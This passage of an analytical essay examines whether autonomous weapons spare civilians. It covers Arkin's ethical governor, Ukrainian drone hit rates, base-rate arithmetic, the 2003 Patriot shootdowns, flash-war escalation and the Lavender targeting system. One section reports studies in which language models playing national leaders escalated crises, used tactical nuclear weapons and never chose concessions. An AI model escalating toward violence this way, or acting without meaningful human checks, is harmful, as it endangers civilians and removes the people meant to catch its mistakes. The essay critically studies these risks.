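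A robot doesn't get angry, and it has no life to protect. A soldier who can't tell whether someone in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but an army can let a robot wait and accept its loss. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information faster. He hopes they will avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to read new information as confirming what they already believe. That tendency may have contributed to the decision by the USS Vincennes, an American warship, to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

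The survey shows that some soldiers behave badly, but it mostly covers blows, damaged property and attitudes. It doesn't show how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which is the rate a machine would have to improve on. The point about self-preservation also applies to remotely piloted aircraft, whose operators are in no danger, and Arkin himself refers to well-documented abuses of Predator and Reaper drones. Software can also make a mistake like the Vincennes one without stress, for instance if its training data has led it to associate a certain kind of truck with soldiers.

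Arkin also tried to show how an army could build restraint into a machine. His laboratory designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it runs through a series of checks:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? Planners set the threshold before the mission.
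2. Would the attack break a prohibition in the laws of war or in the mission's orders? One of the stored rules forbids attacks near cultural landmarks.
3. Do the orders require an attack on this kind of target? If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target without causing too much other damage? The governor searches the combinations for the least harmful one, then compares the expected harm with a table of how much the target's importance can justify.

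The robot does not attack if the answer to the second question is yes or the answer to any of the others is no. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it was allowed to attack, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a point to release a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

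These simulations tested whether software can apply rules to facts it already has. They didn't test whether a robot could establish those facts, because the researchers assumed that target recognition would eventually be accurate enough. They also made up the figures for the weapons and acceptable harm. Arkin described the work as "baby-steps" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. His list of remaining problems included recognising targets in the field and recognising people who are wounded or surrendering. He thought robots could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

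### The American case for precision

Governments have also made a version of the humanitarian case. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for members of the CCW, describes five ways in which autonomy-related technology could protect civilians. Munitions can disarm themselves once they have served their purpose. Software can help commanders notice civilians in hours of surveillance video and predict the damage from a strike. Weapons can find and hit their targets more accurately. Robots can scout ahead of troops, so that fewer soldiers come under fire and have to shoot back at once.

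The paper relies on examples such as the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Greater accuracy also lets a smaller warhead do the same job. One missile then in development was meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead to within a metre of its target.

These examples support precision much better than they support autonomy. A person chose the bridge as a target. Software that searches video or estimates damage is a decision-support system, and its users still decide whether to attack. The examples closest to autonomous weapons are a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, and a bomb that releases smaller munitions with sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles. An army could get most of the benefits described in the paper while still having a person approve every attack.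 The paper also contains no figures comparing the mistakes of people with those of machines.

The American officials also argued that military and humanitarian aims tend to coincide, because indiscriminate force is wasteful. They mentioned commanders in Iraq who wanted to limit damage to infrastructure to make rebuilding easier. This is a fair point about an army that wants to spare civilians, but it doesn't apply to one that regards harming them as useful.

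### Fewer soldiers at risk

The benefit to soldiers is easier to believe, at least for soldiers on the side that owns the weapons. *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, treats using them to protect American troops as a moral imperative.

*The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Riesen, 2022) builds on a principle that the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed in 2010. Strawser argued that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, so it ought to use drones instead of piloted aircraft wherever they work as well. Riesen applies the principle to autonomous weapons and extends it to the psychological and moral risks of killing. Strawser does not accept its application to autonomous weapons, because he thinks the objections to them are strong enough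 to override it.

Riesen requires that autonomous weapons reliably follow the laws of war. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a summary for the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, he writes that they need only match the average performance of systems with a person in the loop. Someone still has to measure how both perform, so the case for using the weapons to spare soldiers depends on evidence about how civilians would fare.

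Riesen also thinks an army could demand more certainty before it fired, because losing a robot does no direct moral harm. He mentions the engineer John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that would target weapons instead of the people carrying them, so that a civilian who kept a gun for protection would lose only the gun. Riesen concedes that a remotely controlled robot could take the same risks. And if a machine can take the risk of waiting and of disabling people, building it to kill them is harder to justify. But many of the machines armies are buying are loitering munitions, which cannot take prisoners.

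When both sides have autonomous weapons, each side's soldiers also face the enemy's weapons. An army may keep its drone operators well behind the front and still lose many soldiers to enemy drones. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that drones cause most battlefield casualties in Ukraine.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine has also produced the best-known field evidence that automation improves strikes. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) gives a success rate of around 10–20% for drones without autonomous navigation and around 70–80% for drones with it. The software takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Without it, a pilot has to steer by video until impact, and the drone often misses because the enemy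 has jammed the signal or the pilot lacks skill. At these rates, an army needs an average of five to ten drones for each hit without autonomous navigation and one or two with it.

The figures come from Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher whom Breaking Defense (2025) describes as a former adviser to Kyiv. She must have relied on counts from people nearer the front, presumably Ukrainian units and drone manufacturers, and both have reasons to report success. The rounded ranges look more like an informed estimate than the result of a trial in which pilots flew drones with and without the software against similar targets in similar conditions.

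In a later estimate, from October 2025, Kirichenko put the success rate of first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through video goggles, at 30–50% without the software and around 80% with it. This roughly matches Bondar's estimate for drones with the software but not for drones without it. Bondar writes that the software makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, though her ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. Kirichenko's ranges imply about 1.6 to 2.7 times. The difference could come from the amount of jamming, pilot skill or what each source counted as a hit.

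A higher hit rate also doesn't measure how many civilians are spared. Halving the number of misses won't halve civilian casualties, because a drone that loses its signal may crash in an empty field. CSIS adds that precision is "not very high", because Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be good enough for attacking a vehicle in open country, but quite dangerous to residents if the vehicle is outside a block of flats.

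Whether a hit is lawful depends on the choice of target. If a pilot mistakes a family's car for a military one, terminal guidance makes it more likely that the family will die.

These drones are also semi-autonomous, since a person picks the target. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" on the battlefield in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* finds that no country has fielded a system that can plan its route, find its target and choose how to strike it, although Russia has come closest with the V2U. The Ukrainian figures are therefore decent evidence that software can steer a drone well, but not that it can choose whom or what to attack.

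### Why recognising a target is harder than hitting it

Terminal guidance only has to follow a target that a person has already selected, whereas an autonomous weapon has to work out whether what it detects belongs to a class it is allowed to attack. This can be fairly easy with a warship but is often very hard with people, because whether someone is a lawful target depends on facts that a camera may not pick up.

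In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an ICRC legal adviser says that current technology does not understand "contextual signals" the way a person does, and that the risk of misidentification is therefore very high. A wounded soldier still wears a uniform and may be holding a rifle, and a man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Soldiers misjudge such scenes too, sometimes disastrously, but they can use what they know about the village, ask a neighbour or notice that the man has brought his children.

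The enemy will also try to deceive the weapon. CSIS reports that AI can recognise decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, and that the range of target recognition in Ukraine has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. But developers have to keep retraining the software on new data from the front as the enemy changes its methods. An enemy who works out the target profile can hide whatever matches it. They can also park tanks beside a cemetery if they learn that a robot never fires near cemeteries, just as some armed groups already hide among civilians.

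Even without enemy interference, an autonomous weapon may meet conditions that its training data did not cover. A model trained on armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields might do badly in a dusty market town where people drive different vehicles and wear different clothes. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian defends the weapons partly by pointing out that soldiers follow procedures and don't deliberate philosophically over each killing. A reader replied that software tends to work well until its assumptions fail, so autonomous weapons might make fewer small errors but more large ones. Bogosian answered that soldiers' training doesn't match real battles perfectly either.

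Soldiers also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same one. If a thousand drones run the same model and it mistakes a certain farm machine for a rocket launcher, all of them will make that error until someone notices. An average error rate from earlier tests would not reveal this risk.

### When fighters are rare

Suppose 10,000 people live in a district and 50 of them are fighters. A detector examines everyone and classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 99% of the time. It correctly flags about 50 fighters (99% of 50) and wrongly flags about 100 civilians (1% of 9,950). About two out of three people it flags are civilians, even though the manufacturer can truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate.

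The result depends heavily on how common fighters are, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Accuracy on each group | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | about 50 | about 100 | 33% |
| 50 | 99.9% | about 50 | about 10 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |

With 50 fighters in the district, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 1,800 if civilians were to make up less than a tenth of the people it flagged. Where half the people are fighters, civilians make up far less than a tenth of those the original detector flags. The same weapon, with the same software, could therefore be reasonably discriminating on a battlefield that civilians have fled and terrible in an occupied city.

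A soldier who was 99% accurate and examined all 10,000 people would produce the same list. But soldiers rarely examine a whole population. They usually have some reason to suspect a particular house or vehicle, so fighters are more common among the people they examine. Machines make it easy to examine everybody. The same arithmetic applies to software that only recommends targets, like the systems used in Gaza, if the people who receive the list approve it without much checking.

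An army can reduce the problem by confining the weapon to areas where it expects few civilians, or by requiring a second source of evidence before an attack. The second source has to be reasonably independent, because a second look through the same camera with the same model will probably repeat the first mistake.

### Drones in Sudan

The war in Sudan tests the hope that unmanned weapons will spare civilians. *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (UN News, May 2026) reported that drones had caused more than 80% of civilian deaths in the first four months of the year, killing at least 880 people. The share has since fallen, though journalists have applied the 80% figure to the whole year. *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the UN Human Rights Office confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January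 and October, more than 1,630 of them (about 73%) in drone strikes. From July to October, the share was about 62%. The UN counts only deaths it has verified and thinks the real number is considerably higher.

People steered those drones. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots*, which groups Sudan with Ukraine and Gaza, says that humans remain in control for now, though from a great distance. So the deaths in Sudan are not evidence of how often autonomous weapons make mistakes.

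Drone strikes in Sudan partly support Arkin's argument. In the first half of 2026, the UN documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets, 20 on civilian vehicles and 16 on health facilities, according to allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026). Human judgement did not protect the people there. But the operators were far from their targets and had little reason to shoot out of fear for their own lives, so taking soldiers out of danger did not produce the restraint Arkin hoped for.

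An ethical governor might have blocked many of these strikes, but only if the warring parties had chosen to install one and leave its rules switched on. In just over two weeks from 20 October, 29 drone strikes hit electricity facilities and fuel stations in 11 states. The UN attributed them to the Rapid Support Forces, one of the two main parties. A commander who wants to attack fuel stations could give an autonomous weapon a target profile for them, and a more accurate weapon would then destroy more of them.

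The Sudanese figures show that an army can kill large numbers of civilians using aircraft with no pilot on board, but they have limits too. They measure the share of deaths caused by drones, not the number of civilians killed per strike, and they don't show how many people would have died if the two armies had relied on artillery instead.

### What a fair comparison would measure

To find out whether machines make fewer wrongful attacks than people, researchers would have to give both the same decisions. They could, for example, collect footage and intelligence from past operations and have experienced operators and the software separately decide whether to attack. They could then compare those decisions with what investigators had established about the people on the ground. The cases would have to include scenes where nobody fired, because a record of attacks alone omits the civilians whom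 soldiers correctly spared.

Autonomous weapons should be compared with a working military unit that follows its usual procedures. Bogosian, who served in an artillery unit, describes how an observer requests a bombardment, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for nearby civilians and friendly troops, and only then does the gun crew fire. He uses this to argue that human killing in war is already impersonal. The procedure also gives several people a chance to catch an error, so comparing a robot with one frightened soldier is biased in the robot's favour. The test should also include a semi-autonomous weapon with equally good sensors, because otherwise the benefits of better sensors might be credited to the software.

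The researchers would need to count civilians killed and injured for each lawful target destroyed, as well as the proportion of wrong decisions, because a machine that rarely errs might make its mistakes mainly in crowded places. They would also need to test the machine against people trying to fool it and in places absent from its training data, and report those results separately. Even then, the study would measure harm per decision, and total harm would also depend on how often armies attacked, as in the earlier example of a weapon that halved the error rate while the number of attacks tripled.

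Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Footage alone would not settle the question, because software judging a recording cannot move closer or call out, as a person on the scene can. But it would be a start, and armed forces that claim their weapons protect civilians already hold much of the material.

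## What does faster engagement gain, and what does it put at risk?

A military might want an autonomous weapon even if the weapon made as many mistakes as a person, because a person is sometimes too slow to act in time. Suppose a ship's radar first detects an anti-ship missile 25 kilometres away. The missile flies at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, so it will reach the ship in about 37 seconds (25,000 ÷ 680).

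The crew cannot spend all 37 seconds deciding. In an invented example, the radar needs 5 seconds to identify what it has detected, and an officer needs 10 seconds to approve a shot. The ship's interceptors fly as fast as the missile, and the ship launches a new one only after the previous one has missed. The table shows how far from the ship each interceptor would meet the missile.

| Who approves the shots | First shot | Second shot | Third shot |
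|---|---|---|---|
| Software fires every shot | 10.8 km | 5.4 km | 2.7 km |
| An officer approves once and software repeats | 7.4 km | 3.7 km | 1.9 km |
| An officer approves every shot | 7.4 km | 0.3 km | None |

An officer who approves every shot gets only one useful shot, because a missile destroyed 300 metres away may still send wreckage into the ship. If the officer approves once and the software repeats the shot, the ship loses some distance but keeps all three attempts. This works against a single missile, but if ten arrive together, the officer has less than four seconds for each, and some will probably get through if the launcher has to wait for approval.

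Drones are slower. One flying at 50 metres a second would need more than eight minutes to cover the same 25 kilometres, which is plenty of time for a person to decide about one drone. The difficulty is their number. Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 involved about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to CSIS. That is an average of about 170 drones a day. A defender who faces many at once may have too few people to decide about each drone, even if each one is slow enough to allow a decision.

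### Attacks at the attacker's own pace

An army that attacks people or vehicles can often choose when to do it. A column of tanks parked in a wood, for example, will usually still be there in ten minutes. CSIS reports that a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Both armies accept the delay this causes, even in a fast-moving war. They would like software to reduce the number of people needed and to keep the drone on course when jamming cuts the link, but neither use requires a decision in seconds.

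Speed does matter in some attacks. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within a few minutes, and troops under fire can't wait long for help. But a person can approve an attack in that time if the information arrives quickly, so the useful improvement may be to find the launcher and report its position faster.

The stronger argument for speed is about competition. Introducing a podcast interview about AI in warfare, Luisa Rodriguez quotes former US deputy secretary of defense Bob Work, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors hand decisions to machines and "their decisions are bad, but they're faster". CSIS argues that whoever has the better software for connecting drones and sensors "wins more engagements, faster", and that human operators won't be able to keep up with the data or the pace. On this view, each side has to remove delays because the other will, which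 can also start an arms race.

The case for faster engagement is convincing for duels. If two gun batteries have located each other, the first accurate salvo may end the fight. The case is less convincing for a whole campaign, where an army that decides quickly and badly can waste scarce missiles on decoys or hit its own troops.

Even in duels, the advantage lasts only while the other side is slower. Suppose both armies take 60 seconds to approve an attack. One cuts this to 5 seconds and wins most of its duels until the other does the same. Then neither is ahead, and both have lost 55 seconds in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. This is less of a problem for missile defence, because the ship in the earlier example needs to react faster than the missile can reach it, and its defences still help if the enemy's ships have the same ones.

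### How a "flash war" might happen

Paul Scharre has asked whether automated forces on opposing sides might react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates in ways people struggle to control. He calls this a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised the concern in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

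The crash caused about $1 trillion in market losses, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. According to US regulators, one program was selling a large number of stock-index futures, contracts that follow the price of a group of shares. It set its selling rate by the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Every program could contribute to the collapse while following its instructions correctly.

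The futures stopped falling after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers came back, and within the hour most share prices had largely recovered. Regulators later introduced "circuit breakers" that suspend trading in an individual stock if its price moves too far too fast.

The pause worked because a single exchange could stop all the traders at once, under rules they had accepted. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most absurd trades afterwards. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safes. Deaths can't be reversed. Nobody has the authority to halt both armies, and the one that stops first may be attacked while it waits. Leaders can telephone each other, but that takes much longer than five seconds.

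An exchange of fire grows if each shot provokes more than one in reply on average, and faster replies make it grow sooner. Suppose one mistaken shot provokes two in reply, each of those provokes two more, and so on. The tenth round of replies consists of 1,024 shots. It comes after 100 minutes if officers take ten minutes to reply, but after 20 seconds if machines take two seconds, which leaves leaders far less time to intervene. If each shot provokes only half a shot on average, the exchange averages no more than two shots in total, however fast the machines are.

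The risk of escalation also depends on what the weapons are permitted to attack. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles won't trigger return fire unless it hits something else by mistake, but a weapon that may attack whatever launched the missile can. Armies also run out of ammunition, and a missile takes minutes to fly a few hundred kilometres, while a trading program can send another order almost immediately. A flash war is therefore easier to imagine between drone swarms or warships a few kilometres apart than between whole countries. Leaders would probably still decide whether to widen the fighting, but they might have to do so after sailors had died and without being able to tell whether the enemy had intended the attack.

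### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

No flash war has happened, so the closest evidence from real combat comes from automated weapons that mistakenly targeted friendly aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter bombed the system's radar.

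The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, published a summary of its investigation. The Patriots' software had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The Board described three main shortcomings:

- The electronic system that aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly "performed very poorly". This had already happened in many training exercises.
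- Patriot batteries shared little information with other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

In 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two shootdowns in that many flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. But they were also two of the eleven targets in the Board's account, and the other nine were the missiles. Real targets were rare, as they were for the detector that searched for 50 fighters among 10,000 people. The coalition also had more than 60 batteries in the field, each with a radar that could make the same mistake.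 MIT Technology Review attributes the number of batteries to flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength.

The operators were there to supervise, but they did not prevent the shootdowns. One reason, according to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), is that the army had trained the officers for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". This is plausibly a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which the army's training had encouraged.

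The Board wrote that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that it often had too little data to identify the exact ones. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements destroyed the incoming missile and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The case is good evidence that people on the loop can fail to stop a fast mistake, but it is weak evidence about escalation, because Britain was never going to retaliate against the United States. The same mistake involving a neutral country's aircraft could have had very different consequences.

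### A wargame with autonomous forces

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) to explore what happens when the other side responds. Players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. A government that gives its weapons more freedom to fire finds it harder to back down, so the enemy may take its threat more seriously. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which automation appeared to make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. But it also removes the person who might have stopped an accident. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at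 understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

The researchers called their wargame exploratory, and it should be read that way. A wargame can reveal a sequence of events that planners hadn't thought of, but it can't show how likely that sequence is. The players' machines also weren't real, so their behaviour depended on assumptions, which is a serious limitation when the finding is about the machines' speed.

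### Crises played by language models

*Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS study, mentions a slower route to escalation alongside fast weapons, in which planners rely on AI recommendations they can't properly examine. Several research groups have tested language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, by asking them to play or advise national leaders. These experiments don't involve autonomous weapons, but they are relevant to decision-support systems and to what could happen if a government let such a system act by itself.

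The best-known early experiment is by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight simulated countries, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers repeated each simulation ten times, with five models, all now long out of date. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. A later experiment with 12 newer models gave similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

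Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reported much more alarming figures. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the intention. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

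GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was a final turn after which the game would end, so these results don't show what a model does when it has only seconds to think. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

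The accidents in Payne's games are closer to Scharre's worry. The rules occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This twice led GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war after it had chosen something slightly less extreme. The results partly reflect the game's design, since Payne built in the accidents and calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". But real commanders would also struggle to tell an enemy's accident from an attack.

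Other researchers have found models much more restrained. In the geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate once in more than 700 valid decisions. In a sports scenario where they were losing, they chose the equivalent gamble 85.6% of the time. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which AI players kept finding ways out, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game, rather than the models, may cause much of the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which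 difference mattered.

Small changes to a model's instructions can also have a large effect. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That seems too confident after ten runs per version with one model, which still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The result also suggests that a different instruction, or tampering by an enemy, could make a model more aggressive.

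The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8–22% of their answers. The rate of use is far below Payne's 95%, but the two figures measure different things, because Payne counted whole games in which a nuclear attack happened at least once, and each game gave both sides many opportunities to launch one.

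Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a random order. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who consulted such a model once couldn't know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The researchers didn't put the questions to human experts, so the results can't show whether people would have been more consistent or more cautious.

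The simulations are poor predictions of a real crisis because their results depend so much on the rules and instructions. That dependence is itself a good reason for an army to be cautious, because a model that was restrained in testing may not be restrained once an officer gives it a different goal.

### Buying time and limiting mistakes

Fast weapons can also slow a crisis down. If a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile before anyone on board is killed, the government has time to find out who fired it and why. If the missile hits, the government may face demands to retaliate before it knows either. This is a strong argument for automated defence against missiles and drones. It does not support a weapon that automatically strikes back at the launcher, because that weapon makes the decision that the defence was meant to give the government time to consider.

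An army can also limit its own replies without the enemy's agreement. In the earlier example, every shot provoked two more. If one side still fires two shots for each one it receives, but the other fires only one for every four, the exchange shrinks by half with each full round (2 × ¼ = ½). One careful side can therefore stop an accidental exchange from growing, whereas one trader usually can't stop a market from falling. But the careful side takes more fire than it returns, and few commanders would choose that in a war they believed the enemy had started deliberately.

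Limits on area, duration and number of shots work in a similar way. A battery that may fire only twice before an officer renews its permission can shoot down at most two friendly aircraft by mistake in that time. But it may be unable to fire when a third missile arrives, and an enemy who knows the limit could use up both shots with cheap decoys. A limit on area can keep the weapon from firing along the routes that friendly aircraft use. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and procedures that gave Patriot operators more control.

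The right limits on automatic fire depend on how many missiles are coming. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged about one missile every three days on average, so operators could have made more of the decisions themselves for most of the campaign and saved automatic fire for heavy attacks. This requires crews who have practised both ways of working and who get enough warning to change the setting.

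## Where in an attack do people still decide, and how are those decisions being removed?

When a Patriot crew switches its battery to automatic fire, it gives up the decision to approve each shot. People have still chosen where to put the battery, which kinds of object it may fire at and the level of certainty required to fire. An attack involves many such decisions, and an army can automate some of them and leave the rest to people. Whether people control the attack depends on which decisions they keep and how much they know when they make them.

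### The stages of an attack

Suppose a drone is watching a wood where the enemy may have hidden a rocket launcher. The table follows an attack on the launcher from the first sighting to the damage check.

| Stage | What a person can decide | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Where to look, and for what | Scan the video and flag anything unusual |
| Identify | Whether the object is a launcher or a timber lorry | Classify it and give a confidence score |
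| Track | Whether to keep watching it | Follow it, and find it again after it passes under trees |
| Choose | Whether it is worth attacking, and with which weapon | Rank it against other targets and propose a weapon |
| Approve | Whether the attack is lawful and sensible | Attack without asking, if the weapon is autonomous |
| Strike | Whether to call the attack off | Steer the weapon to the target |
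| Assess | Whether to attack again, and whether something went wrong | Compare images from before and after |

In most attacks, people still choose the target and approve the strike. Software already does much of the work before that. The Pentagon's Maven project, which began in 2017, automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. At the strike, terminal guidance takes over and steers the weapon on its final approach to the target.

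Having a person approve an attack may not achieve much if software has done everything before that stage. An analyst who has studied blurred video for ten minutes knows how doubtful the identification is, but the officer who approves the attack may see only a symbol on a map with a score beside it. People are also needed at the last stage, because if nobody checks what the weapon hit, the army can't learn that its software confuses timber lorries with launchers.

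### One approval for many attacks

With an autonomous weapon, a single approval covers a whole area, period and class of target.

Suppose the weapon searches an area for launchers, and a civilian lorry that it would mistake for a launcher drives in once every ten hours on average. If the lorries arrive at random, the chance that at least one appears within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 5% for half an hour and about 59% for nine hours, which is as long as a Harpy can circle. If an officer had to approve each attack, the same lorries would arrive, but the officer could look at them before deciding.

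Approving an attack in advance is still a human decision, as when artillery officers approve an hour's shelling before it starts. A commander who decides the day before, with a lawyer and a map of the local schools, may judge better than one who has ten seconds under fire. But the decision can be no better than the forecast of what the weapon will encounter, so advance approval works much better for a weapon used in a stretch of open sea for 20 minutes than for one used in a town for a day.

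### Too many attacks to supervise

An army can instead keep an operator on the loop, but this works only if the operator can spot a mistake in time, which the Patriot crews in Iraq did not manage.

Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each of which finds a possible target every five minutes. Together they find one every 15 seconds on average. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the operator can check at most half of the targets. If the army has set the drones to wait for approval, they don't attack the rest, but if it has set them to attack unless the operator objects, they attack targets that nobody has checked.

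The operator has the same screen and the same stop button in both cases. But a person is on the loop only if they can intervene in time, so in half of the attacks in the second case, people are out of the loop. An army that wants speed has a reason to prefer that setting, and it could still describe every drone as supervised.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

A procedure can also still require human approval after that approval has stopped meaning much. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that Yuval Abraham described in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

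Lavender was a decision-support system because it did not fire weapons itself, and a person approved each bombing. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and described himself as a "stamp of approval". The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

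The officers also said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 10% of them wrong, and then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The people listed by mistake included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who had the same name as a militant. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking whether a target was a man would have caught very few of these mistakes, since most of the people wrongly listed were presumably men too.

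The same officers said other stages had also lost their human checks. A second program tracked suspects and alerted the army when they went home, where the army often bombed them with their families. Sometimes the suspect had left before the bomb fell. The army had also stopped assessing who had died in strikes on low-ranking suspects, although those assessments would have been its best chance to learn how often the lists were wrong.

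The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The officers' version rests on testimony that outsiders can't fully check. Six people can't speak for a whole army, and those who talk to journalists may be unusually critical of it. But they described their own conduct in unflattering detail. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence had also described a tool that searched for people resembling known militants, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. The two accounts of the 20 seconds may conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent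 examination that officers with dozens of names to get through in a day don't carry out.

### Why people agree with the machine

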